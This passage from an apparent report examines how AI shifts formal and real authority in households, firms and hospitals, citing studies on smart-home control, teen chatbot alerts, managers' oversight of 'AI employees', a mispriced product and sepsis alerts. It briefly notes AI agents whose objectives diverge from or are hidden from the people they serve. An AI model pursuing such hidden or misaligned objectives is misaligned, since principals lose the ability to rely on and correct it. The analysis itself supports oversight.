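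Organisations may sometimes want authority to move to an AI system. Park suggests that managers may prefer to delegate decisions that divide them, such as how to trade safety against speed, because a system that rules out some options saves them an argument. This idea is plausible, but Park has not tested it.

### Advisers without interests, approvers without knowledge

α is below 1 because Aghion and Tirole's adviser wants things for himself, such as perks, an easier job or a better career. An AI system's proposals can also conflict with the principal's goals if its objective is badly specified, and *Artificial Intelligence in Government* adds biased training data and mistakes in the model's design as causes. The formula for *E* still works if α measures this mismatch, since the principal loses the same amount whether her adviser is selfish or has misunderstood the task.

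The remedies are different, however. The principal can offer a person a bonus or a promotion if things go well, but with an AI system she has to change the instructions, the training or the vendor. Twenty copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas some of the faults of twenty human advisers will cancel out. Some AI agents will also in effect have interests, because they work for somebody else. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to act for different users and organisations, or for other agents, with objectives the principal does not know.

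A harder problem is that the principal in the model knows α, while few buyers of AI systems do. A buyer can estimate it by comparing the AI's proposals with her own choices in cases where she has found the best option herself. Suppose α is the chance that they favour the same option. In the table's second row, she and the AI are both informed in about 14 of every 100 cases. If α is 0.9, they should disagree once or twice in those 14, and if it is 0.5, about seven times. Even with reduced checking, she would therefore soon discover that an AI was badly overrated, provided that she keeps count of the disagreements and does not change her mind to match the AI. Experiments can test whether people manage this.

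She would learn much less from the approval rate alone. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the principal to reject. With AI, a low rate of overruling could also reflect good advice or little checking. Both explanations are possible for the radiologists who came to reject fewer of their tool's findings. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

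Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the AI's authority as evidence comes in. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independent process it has already validated. The AI's weight depends on its record and the risk involved. Dixon keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from its measured reliability, so that it cannot gain authority just by stating high confidence. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did better than simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler method that quickly fell back on the validated process did best.

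The proposal suits an investment fund, which can put 60% of its money where the AI suggests and soon see the result. A hospital must either approve a scan or refuse it, and may not find out for years whether a refusal did harm. The hospital could still apply the idea by letting the AI decide more kinds of request as its record improves.

Dixon's method also needs a working alternative to the AI. In theory an organisation can always take authority back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can overturn any subordinate's decision, so she keeps formal authority and can only lend decision rights informally. That seems even truer of software, which cannot sue for breach of contract. But *Artificial Intelligence in Government* warns that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and money already spent make delegation hard to revoke.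 In the model, a principal who switched off the AI and worked without any adviser would get a payoff of 0.5 if she had kept her skills, but 0.25 if years of approving its proposals had made learning twice as hard for her.

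## Authority in families

In households, parents commonly have authority over their children, partners share authority over joint matters such as money and the home, and relatives may make decisions for someone who needs care.

A parent's authority exists for the child's benefit, which limits it. A father can make his daughter go to the dentist, but he may not keep her out of school to mind his shop. His authority also shrinks as she grows up. Since the Gillick case of 1985, for instance, English law has let a child under 16 consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. In a couple, neither partner has a right to give the other orders, so they have to agree or get into the habit of leaving a subject to one of them. Someone who cares for a relative often feels they have more authority over that person than they do. A father waiting for a scan keeps the right to make his own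 decisions as long as he is able to, even if his daughter arranges all his appointments.

Families seldom write their rules down. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and asked 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 how they settle the use of lights, water and air conditioning. One mother laughed at the idea of a family meeting about it. The rules existed mainly as reminders, and they had exceptions that would be hard to write down. For example, leaving a light on is waste unless a child is afraid of the dark. Who may set a rule also varies by subject. For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults in Bangladeshi Muslim families and concluded that older relatives often remained the guides on religion and family life, while younger ones increasingly advised on online risks, doubtful information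 and AI.

Software cannot run on understandings like these. It needs an account, permissions and settings, so somebody has to fix in advance what the family used to settle as it went along. (Many household devices follow timers or simple rules and are not AI systems in the strict sense, but they raise the same question of who controls the settings.)

### Who holds the account

In their 2019 study of shared smart homes, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner called the person who wants the devices the "driver". According to the summary of their findings in *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), drivers were usually men. They were more interested than the rest of the household in learning how the devices worked, and the others relied on them to change anything.

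In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) studied smart homes through a survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and follow-up one-hour interviews. They distinguish pilot users, who introduce new functions to the home, from passenger users, who do not. This division was common in homes with several users. The devices reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit them into their own routines.

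Ten of the Taiwanese fathers had put the air conditioning in a child's bedroom on an automatic schedule. Heather, a stay-at-home mother, could change such a schedule only through her husband's phone. Another father, Tyler, sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant had broken.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the partners in these homes have equal formal authority, but the one who configures the system has more real authority. How much more depends on the device. Brandon, an engineer, capped his family's water heater at 42°C to save energy. His wife Ashley found that cold and turned it up to 50°C in winter, but he turned it down again. She eventually gave in and started adjusting it herself before each shower. This was tiresome, but both of them could reach the control. Heather had no such option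 when her husband was out with his phone. A platform with several users does not always solve this problem. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) cites a finding that other people have difficulty controlling a smart home when its primary user is away.

Holding the account also involves chores. *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) summarises research that describes fixing and extending the system as a recognised household duty, which usually falls to men. The paper's own study followed 35 people in 16 shared homes, recruited through a Facebook group for one supplier's smart-home technology, so they were probably keener on gadgets than most people. In the Taiwanese research, both parents took part in only two of the 21 families, so in the others one partner described the arrangement and the other had no chance to dispute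 it.

### Watching instead of asking

A mother who wants to know whether her son is home can telephone him or, if the house has a smart lock, read its log. *On the Principle of Accountability* describes studies in which parents used such logs to see when their children came home, and a husband used a lock to monitor when others came and went. The lock both automates and informates, in Zuboff's sense, because it opens the door and records who opened it. Unlike asking, reading the log gives the other person no chance to explain, refuse or lie, and doesn't tell them that somebody wants to know.

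Families can still agree on how to use cameras at home. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports interviews with domestic workers in Britain, who also described their own homes. One participant said that her family might glance at one another through the camera, but that secret monitoring would go against their values. Another participant's father had bought the cameras and kept the only administrator's account because he saw himself as head of the family, so only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. A family like his has little outside help in changing the arrangement, because data-protection law generally exempts purely household use from the duties it places on organisations.

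Monitoring an older relative raises the same difficulty with the generations reversed. Suppose the woman whose father is waiting for his scan puts motion sensors in his flat after he has a fall. She used to phone every morning, but now the app shows her that he is up. If he falls again, she will probably know sooner. But he no longer gets the call in which he might have mentioned that his hip hurts, and she now also knows how late he goes to bed. He agreed to the sensors because of falls, but that does not settle whether she may use them to count his visitors. People can easily treat consent for one purpose as consent for another. *On the Principle of Accountability* reports that people who gave someone outside the home access to its devices, for reasons that included the safety of older people, often gave full access instead of choosing what to share.

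Records can also help the person with less control. Ashley suspected that Brandon's many devices were driving up the electricity bill, but neither could prove it. She sketched an app that would show each appliance's electricity use, so that they could argue from the same figures. Seven of the mothers in the study by Hong and colleagues proposed a central screen for viewing or managing appliances across the house. A shared record gives people something to discuss, provided everyone can read it.

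### A chatbot as a source of advice

A chatbot cannot give a teenager permission to do anything. But if a boy drops physics because a chatbot recommended it, the chatbot has had some real authority over a choice that formally belonged to him, his parents and his school.

A study that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published in November 2026 suggests that young people often ask for such advice. The researchers interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* gives the medians across countries: 82% had used AI to answer a question, 68% to get advice on a worry or decision, and 33% as company or a friend. Among daily users of AI, the figure for company or friendship was 50%. However, Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that in 14 of the countries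 the survey was online and did not select people at random. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face only in Kenya and South Africa. The percentages are therefore a rough guide, and many respondents are adults over whom parents have no formal authority.

More young Europeans find it easy to confide in their parents than in a chatbot. Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 68% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with a chatbot, 49% with healthcare professionals and 37% with psychologists. Chatbots may therefore compete more with professionals than with parents. But RAND found that the share of American adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots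 for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in a later survey, as AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports.

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as company had about 70% greater odds of high loneliness than other young people, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The increase in probability is smaller than 70%. For example, if 25% of other young people were very lonely, about 36% of those who used AI as company would be. The researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

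Studies that follow the same people over time can provide better evidence. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one that tracked chatbot use, loneliness and major life events among more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months. It found fairly clearly that talking to a chatbot did not make people less lonely. This makes it less likely that the Gallup result reflects only lonely people seeking company. But a year of observation cannot rule out every other cause, and chatbots may have helped some people even if they did not help on average.

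### When a teenager confides in a chatbot

Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she often wishes she would not wake up. Whether her mother finds out depends largely on rules that neither the girl nor her mother wrote.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager could link their accounts if both agreed. The parent could then set quiet hours or switch off certain features, but could not read the conversations. If the software detected signs of serious danger, trained reviewers looked at the case and decided whether to alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needed to know to keep the teenager safe.

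| Part of the decision | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Whether to link the accounts | Parent and teenager together; the teenager can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent |
| What counts as serious danger | OpenAI |
| Whether this conversation qualifies | OpenAI's software, then its reviewers |
| How much the parent learns | OpenAI |
| What to do next | The parent and the teenager, with a doctor if necessary |

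The mother has the authority to look after her daughter, but she can use it only if a company's staff decide to tell her something. The company can also change the rules. CDR.cz's *„Nikdy mě neodsoudí.“ AI společníci si získávají důvěru osamělých dětí* reports that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, introduced a feature called Parental Insights after the parents of a Florida teenager sued over his suicide. A parent who relied on one vendor's alerts would learn nothing from them if her daughter used another vendor's chatbot.

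The most important setting is the threshold for an alert. If 100 of every 100,000 teenage users are in serious danger in a given week, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else, it will produce 1,089 flags. Only 90 of these, or about 8%, will concern someone in danger. Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they do not know the teenager and may not recognise a song lyric or a joke. A stricter threshold would spare families some needless frights but miss more of the teenagers in danger.

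A parent can sit with the girl that night and take her to a doctor in the morning, which a vendor cannot do. This is a strong reason to tell the parent. But a teenager who expects a report may stop confiding in the chatbot without starting to confide in her mother, and in some homes a parent is the person she is afraid of. Doctors face the same conflict. They often keep a teenager's confidence but break it when there is a serious risk. However, a doctor can question the patient first and has to answer to a professional regulator for the choice.

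*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on families and language models, proposes letting children preview what a system will share, letting adults explain why they want access, and letting families dispute what the system has inferred. It rejects both unrestricted access and complete parental visibility as a rule for every activity. The proposal works well for a diary or a quarrel with a friend. In an emergency there may be no time for a preview, so the vendor should explain before the first conversation what would trigger an alert and who would receive it. Letting teenagers name another trusted adult to receive alerts would help in homes where telling a parent is dangerous, though it would take a decision away from parents who have done nothing wrong.

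### Night watch over an insulin pump

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops producing insulin, and either high or low blood glucose can become an emergency. Parents of these children lose sleep because they are anxious and have to get up to treat high or low readings, according to *Sleep Quality and Quantity in Caregivers of Children with Type 1 Diabetes*. A hybrid closed-loop system takes over part of the work of managing glucose. A sensor on the child's body measures glucose, and a program adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The family still enters information about meals.

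Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes 14 days in the life of a ten-year-old with such a system. The child's glucose was more stable than before, but somebody had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights. Pressure on the sensor, which a child can cause by lying on it, repeatedly made its readings inaccurate, and the system stopped the insulin. The child's glucose then rose too high, and the carers made 18 manual corrections over the two weeks. Frequent alarms also produced signs of alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms because they hear so many.

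The system had taken over many decisions about doses, and the carers now had to judge whether to trust those decisions, knowing that a mistaken correction at three in the morning could harm the child. Altnickel chose one child and one fortnight, so the case shows how the carers' burden can change form, but not how often it does.

Other families may have an easier time. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* reports interviews with 12 young people, aged 16 on average, who used a system that needs no information about meals. The system reduced the daily burden of managing their diabetes. The difference may come from the greater automation, the users' ages or the studies' methods, since the interviewers asked patients about their days and Altnickel recorded a family's nights.

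The alarms also affect who is in charge as the child grows up. *Closed-Loop Therapy and Sleep in Young People* notes that young people begin to take more responsibility for their diabetes in adolescence. If a mother's phone still receives her son's readings when he is sixteen, she can sleep better knowing that an alarm will wake her, but she can also message him at lunch about every high reading. The family then has to decide when she should stop receiving the readings, which hardly came up when she had to be in the same room to check.

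### Housework, planning and control

Systems like these could relieve whoever does most of the noticing and reminding. Among the Taiwanese families this was more often the mother, and one said that reminding children went on "all day, every day". Another, Samantha, asked her son whether a robot would be more effective than a mother's reminders. He said yes, "because it is not a person", and she took him to mean that a robot would not nag. In *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) studied 31 Australian early adopters, who valued smart homes for small conveniences and as a way of caring for the family. An AI agent could take over some of the noticing too, for example by reading the school's messages, finding that a form is due on Thursday and asking whichever parent is free to sign it.

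Whether she gets the relief depends on how the household sets up the agent. Brandon also put his daughter Emma's air conditioning on an automatic schedule, but Emma falls asleep at different times, so Ashley waits until she is asleep and starts the shut-off timer by hand. Ashley often forgets, and the next morning Brandon messages her that the air conditioner is still running. The automation created a new task for Ashley and let Brandon check whether she had done it. An agent that reads school messages could have the same effect if the father connects it to his account and the mother receives its list of jobs. Hong and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent on housework, so their study does not show whether such systems reduce the total.

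Tyler's ideal was for smart devices to make communication unnecessary. This would spare his family some arguments, but those arguments also let his wife and child object to his choices. Hong and colleagues suggest that a device could show whose comfort a setting serves and who last changed it, and that settings could lapse unless the family renews them. Geeng and Roesner recommended ordinary mechanical switches for basic functions. Both ideas seem sensible, and visitors could use the switches too. Each family member could also have a separate agent, though the agents would then have to coordinate.

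These remedies assume that people in the home can safely disagree. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites research on abusers who controlled the temperature, hot water and lighting to exert power over a partner. *On the Principle of Accountability* describes abusers who tracked, manipulated and threatened their partners through functions they had permission to use, so better protection against hackers would not have stopped them. Equal access could make matters worse if it let an abuser see more of what his partner does. She needs a way to cut off his access without his approval, including after one of them moves out. But an abuser could use the same procedure to lock her out, and when two people each claim the home, the vendor will often have no good way of knowing whom to believe.

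## Managers' authority in firms

When people in a firm disagree, one of them usually has the right to overrule the other, unlike a couple who disagree about the settings of their smart home. Managerial authority is the right to direct other people's work within the limits of a contract. An employment contract seldom lists every task, so the employer decides the details as the work goes along. For example, a shop manager can move an assistant from the till to the stockroom, but cannot send her to paint his house. A manager's authority is also limited to what the firm has granted, such as the right to approve refunds of up to £200.

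AI is changing managers' authority in two opposite ways. Software now gives employees some of the instructions that managers used to give, but firms are also putting managers in charge of AI agents. Both changes can affect the same manager. For example, a depot manager may no longer choose the drivers' routes, but may have to approve the invoices that an agent prepares.

### Software that directs workers

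Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work of directing, assessing and disciplining workers. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, is the best-known account of it and describes six methods. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending a course of action. They assess workers by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

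A courier could meet all six in one day. Her app shows her only the next address and suggests a route. It logs each stop and combines the log with customers' ratings into a score. Couriers with high scores get first choice of shifts, and those whose scores fall below a threshold lose their accounts.

When an app assigns a worker's routes, the right to command her still belongs to the company, not the app, within the limits of her contract. But the supervisor who used to assign the routes has lost much of his discretion. If she tells him that her route is impossible, he may be unable to explain or change it, and her complaint then has to reach whoever sets the software's targets.

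In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 firms on this kind of software, some of which follows simple rules and is not AI. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but a common worry was that it was unclear who was accountable if a tool led to a wrong decision.

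Workers may also respond differently to a machine's judgement than to a manager's. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment in which AI performance feedback created value for the company, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI offset the gain. Disclosure did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer. The researchers suggest that AI should give feedback to these employees and human managers should give it to newer ones. Keeping the source secret would avoid the loss, but an employee who wanted to dispute her rating would not know that it came from AI.

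AI may also give workers a reason to disobey their managers. *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (Chen, 2026) is a registered field experiment on workers who look after ponds and receive AI recommendations that sometimes conflict with their managers' orders. It will test whether the AI makes workers more likely to follow those orders or gives them a justification for not following them.

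### Managers who supervise agents

Evidence on how firms supervise agents comes mainly from surveys. One of the larger ones is Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), a joint project of the Wharton business school and the research firm GBK Collective. According to the press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), the study surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at American enterprises and found that 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows.

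Most of these firms keep a person in the process. According to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do the work but require a person's approval before it takes effect. Another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. The most common arrangement therefore leaves managers with formal authority over work they did not do and may not have time to repeat.

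Microsoft's Jared Spataro calls a person who builds, delegates to and manages agents an "agent boss". ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in Britain and the United States. Six in ten of those who managed agents said that confidently wrong outputs made their jobs harder, and a third of all the workers did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

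### An experiment with "AI employees"

Some firms give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisational chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then tested whether calling an AI system an employee changes how carefully managers check its work.

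Wiles and colleagues gave each manager 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which they had planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly told them one of three things about who wrote the drafts. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write them. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The third read that a human employee called Alex had written them. The researchers analysed 813 managers after excluding people who dropped out or failed an attention check.

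The accuracy score combined the share of planted errors that a manager found with the share of her flags that marked real errors. Managers could also ask for another reviewer, and nearly all did when this was free. In a second version, managers who asked gained three prize tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

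| Outcome | "AI tool" label, firms with AI on the chart | Change with "AI employee" label, all firms | Change with "AI employee" label, firms with AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 44 | −0.4 | −7 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | +3 points | +22 points |
| Accountability given to oneself, out of 100 | 51 | −2 | −9 |
| Accountability given to the AI system, out of 100 | 19 | +3 | +8 |

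Across all firms, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. In firms with AI on their organisation charts, the label reduced the accuracy score by 16% and raised requests for further review by 44%, and managers shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI. The human employee label did not have the same effects.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's mistakes as their own but an employee's mistakes as the employee's. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares giving an AI agent that label with calling a spreadsheet Steve and eventually believing that Steve made the mistake. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* quotes a manager who described a firm where people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, got something wrong. A firm cannot withhold a bonus from an AI agent, so blaming it gives nobody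 a reason to be more careful next time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager who checks an agent's document less carefully keeps formal authority over it but gives the software more real authority over its content.

### How much a subgroup result can bear

The striking findings all come from a minority of the managers, those at firms with AI on the chart. If they made up 23% of the managers in the experiment, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each label. Their accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Accuracy among the other managers rose by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The average of these changes, weighted by group size, is the overall change of −0.4 points.

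The effect of the label on accuracy differed by 8.4 points between the two kinds of firm. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points, so the real difference could be large or trivial. The evidence is stronger for requests for further review and weaker for accountability, because the interval for the points managers gave themselves just includes zero.

Researchers who test enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance. If a label makes no difference and they divide the managers in ten unrelated ways, there is a 40% chance that at least one division will look significant at the usual 5% level. Publishing the analysis plan in advance can rule this out. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment with its outcomes and expected sample, but the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether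 the team had always meant to separate firms by their charts. However, managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, and it is reasonable to expect the label "AI employee" to mean more in firms that already have AI employees. Splitting managers by how often they used AI, by industry or by company size did not produce the same pattern.

Even if the difference is real, the charts may not have caused it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but firms chose whether to list agents. Those that did were larger on average, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. Some other feature of these firms might make people check less when they hear of an AI employee. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, because ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months while the manager had only recently started using the AI tool. This is less of a concern because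 the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his drafts less accurately.

The requests for further review may have been reasonable, although HRD quotes Wiles as saying that managers were "kicking it down the road". Managers in these firms who saw the tool label found only 37% of the errors on average, and those who saw the AI employee label found fewer. Someone who has missed most of the errors ought to ask for help. On the researchers' own measure, the AI employee label made these managers' decisions about whether to ask match their performance more closely. The cost to the firm depends on whether the second reviewer reads the document carefully or assumes that the first one did.

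*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports an 18% fall in errors found but omits that the effect appeared only in firms with AI on the organization chart. BCG, a consulting firm, employs several of the researchers. A firm that already has named agents has good reason to plant some errors and see whether its managers find them. For other firms, the experiment is weak evidence that naming an agent will make managers careless.

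There is also little evidence that giving AI agents human names helps. Kropp and colleagues report that treating AI as an employee did not meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt it. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, nevertheless recommends treating agents more like employees, by which he means giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation while people remain responsible for oversight. A firm could do all of this without giving the agent a human name. Wiles and colleagues also want a particular person to answer for each agent, so they disagree with Fuller less than the papers' titles suggest.

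### Who answers and who is in charge

Wharton's researchers also asked managers who should be responsible when an AI system makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that the employee using the agent, that person's boss and the firm's risk team each got about a quarter of the votes. Roughly one manager in ten blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Korst told Bloomberg, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often say they have never thought about it.

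The split does not show that individual firms are confused, because respondents came from many companies, and each could have a clear but different rule. They may also have understood "responsible" differently. Someone who chose the employee might have been thinking of who caused the error, while someone who chose the risk team might have been thinking of whose job it was to prevent it. Korst's remark is better evidence of a real gap, although it is only his impression.

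Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives at American organisations with more than a thousand employees. Three in four expected IT leaders to take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice as many as would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten agreed that their IT department had not formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if executives are worried. But if the figures are even roughly right, many executives expect to answer for agents that they did not choose and may not know about.

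Board members and top executives also disagree about who is responsible for leading AI. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 board members and executives in February and March 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Of the board members, 90% placed responsibility with the C-suite (the chief executive and other top officers) and their direct reports. Among C-suite executives, 32% named the C-suite as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the C-suite and 17% the heads of functions such as finance or legal.

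The contrast is smaller than it seems. The board members' answer covered two levels of management, and 54% of the executives chose one of them. Many business leaders and heads of functions probably belong to those levels too. Another explanation, from Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer, is that AI affects so many departments that executives see shared ownership as normal, while directors take it to mean nobody is in charge.

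A second Pearl Meyer survey, of 116 people in May and June, asked whether it was clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 34% of C-suite executives said it was consistently clear, compared with 53% of board members and 57% of senior managers below the C-suite. These groups are small. If 40 of the respondents were C-suite executives, for example, the margin of error on their figure would be about 15 percentage points either way. The result is still a warning, because the executives who are supposed to make these decisions were the least likely to say it was clear who made them.

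### An agent that set prices

A pricing mistake at an American consumer electronics company shows why it matters who has this authority. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described the case to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur retells it without naming the electronics company. A marketing employee used AI to set and post product prices. Because of a mistake in the instructions, one of the company's main devices was listed at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders.

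The only limits described in the account are those the employee wrote into the instructions. Somebody must also have allowed a marketing employee to connect AI to the live price list. That decision was more important, because without the connection the mistake would have produced a faulty draft and no orders. It is unclear from the account who gave this permission or whether the company had a rule about large discounts.

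The company took three hours to correct the price, while orders came in at an average of about four a minute. An alert after five minutes might have limited the damage to a couple of dozen orders, if it had reached someone with the authority to take down the price without first finding the employee.

Who bore the loss depends partly on whether the company honoured the orders, which the account leaves out. Suppose each device costs the company $700. Selling 700 of them at $150 would lose the owners $550 on each, or $385,000 in total. If the company cancelled the orders, the customers lost their bargain and the company lost some of their goodwill. Either way, the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with a decision it had no part in. The AI vendor may well have paid nothing. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major provider's terms make business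 customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, though courts do not always allocate losses as contracts specify.

Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary agent with better limits, called Heath Ledger, which works in a finance department. When an invoice arrives, it extracts the amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order and drafts a memo about any discrepancies. It can ask for missing documents or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a manager has to approve the payment before any money leaves the firm.

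The electronics company could have divided its pricing in a similar way. The agent could propose any price but publish only changes of up to 5%, and a pricing manager would have to approve anything larger. The price list's own software should enforce the cap, since a cap in the agent's instructions could fail through the same kind of mistake that caused the discount. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* suggests a similar split for invoices, where an agent settles small variances itself but changes to a supplier's bank details go through a separate check outside its control. With such limits, a genuine clearance sale would have to wait for the manager, and if he had to approve hundreds of changes a day, he would probably stop reading them.

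ITPro also quotes Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware. She says an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for its design, while an employee who reviews one case is responsible only for the decision they could really make. By that standard, the marketing employee should answer for the faulty instructions, and whoever let an unchecked instruction change live prices should answer for the three hours and most of the 700 orders.

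## Clinicians' and insurers' authority in health services

Professional authority is the right to judge a case based on training and a licence. It combines expertise with the right to direct others, so a doctor can both diagnose pneumonia and authorise a nurse to give the antibiotic. The people who hold it answer mainly to their peers, such as the colleagues who review a patient's unexpected death. A firm can give a marketing employee the right to set prices and withdraw it the next day, but a hospital has less power over its doctors. It can dismiss a surgeon or close her clinic, but a manager without a medical licence cannot replace her diagnosis with his own.

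An insurer's authority comes from a contract or a statute and covers payment. It may refuse to pay for an operation, but it cannot forbid a surgeon to perform it. If the patient cannot afford the $20,000 price, though, the refusal usually prevents the operation. The surgeon then keeps formal authority over the treatment, while the insurer has much of the real authority.

AI systems now advise clinicians and insurers. How much authority these systems gain depends largely on who can depart from their advice and how difficult or risky it is for that person to do so.

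### Sepsis alerts at Duke

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but often hard to diagnose. Duke University and its health system developed Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning, a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, the project team wanted an emergency department routine that would burden front-line staff as little as possible. From 5 November 2018, rapid response nurses monitored the risk scores and passed warnings to the emergency doctors.

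The team had decided who would call whom, but the nurses had to work out how to make the calls succeed. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) found that the nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital. They had to work around the hierarchy between nurses and doctors, manage people's feelings and choose how to present each score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. The technologists Barley studied at Suburban had needed similar tact with inexperienced radiologists.

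Some doctors were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them, and asked why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," says Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

When the nurse phoned about a sepsis warning from the software, the doctor could reject it, and he kept the right to diagnose and treat. He risked dismissing a real case of sepsis. The nurse did not have the same freedom, because if she kept a doubtful warning to herself and the patient got worse, she would have had trouble explaining why. The software influenced treatment by determining which patients she called about, but whether the doctors listened depended on her standing with them.

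This is a case study of one health system, and Elish was close to the project, having co-written *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with members of the Duke team. Some of the friction might have arisen without AI, since juniors often find it hard to question a senior's judgement. A fair comparison would have nurses make the same calls based on a paper checklist. But with a checklist, Sarro could at least have told the doctor that the patient had a fever and falling blood pressure.

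Elish and Watkins conclude that hospitals undervalue the nurses' work because few people see it. This matters for budgets as well as fairness, because a hospital that buys a similar system but leaves out the nurses doesn't have the system Duke used.

### One radiologist or two

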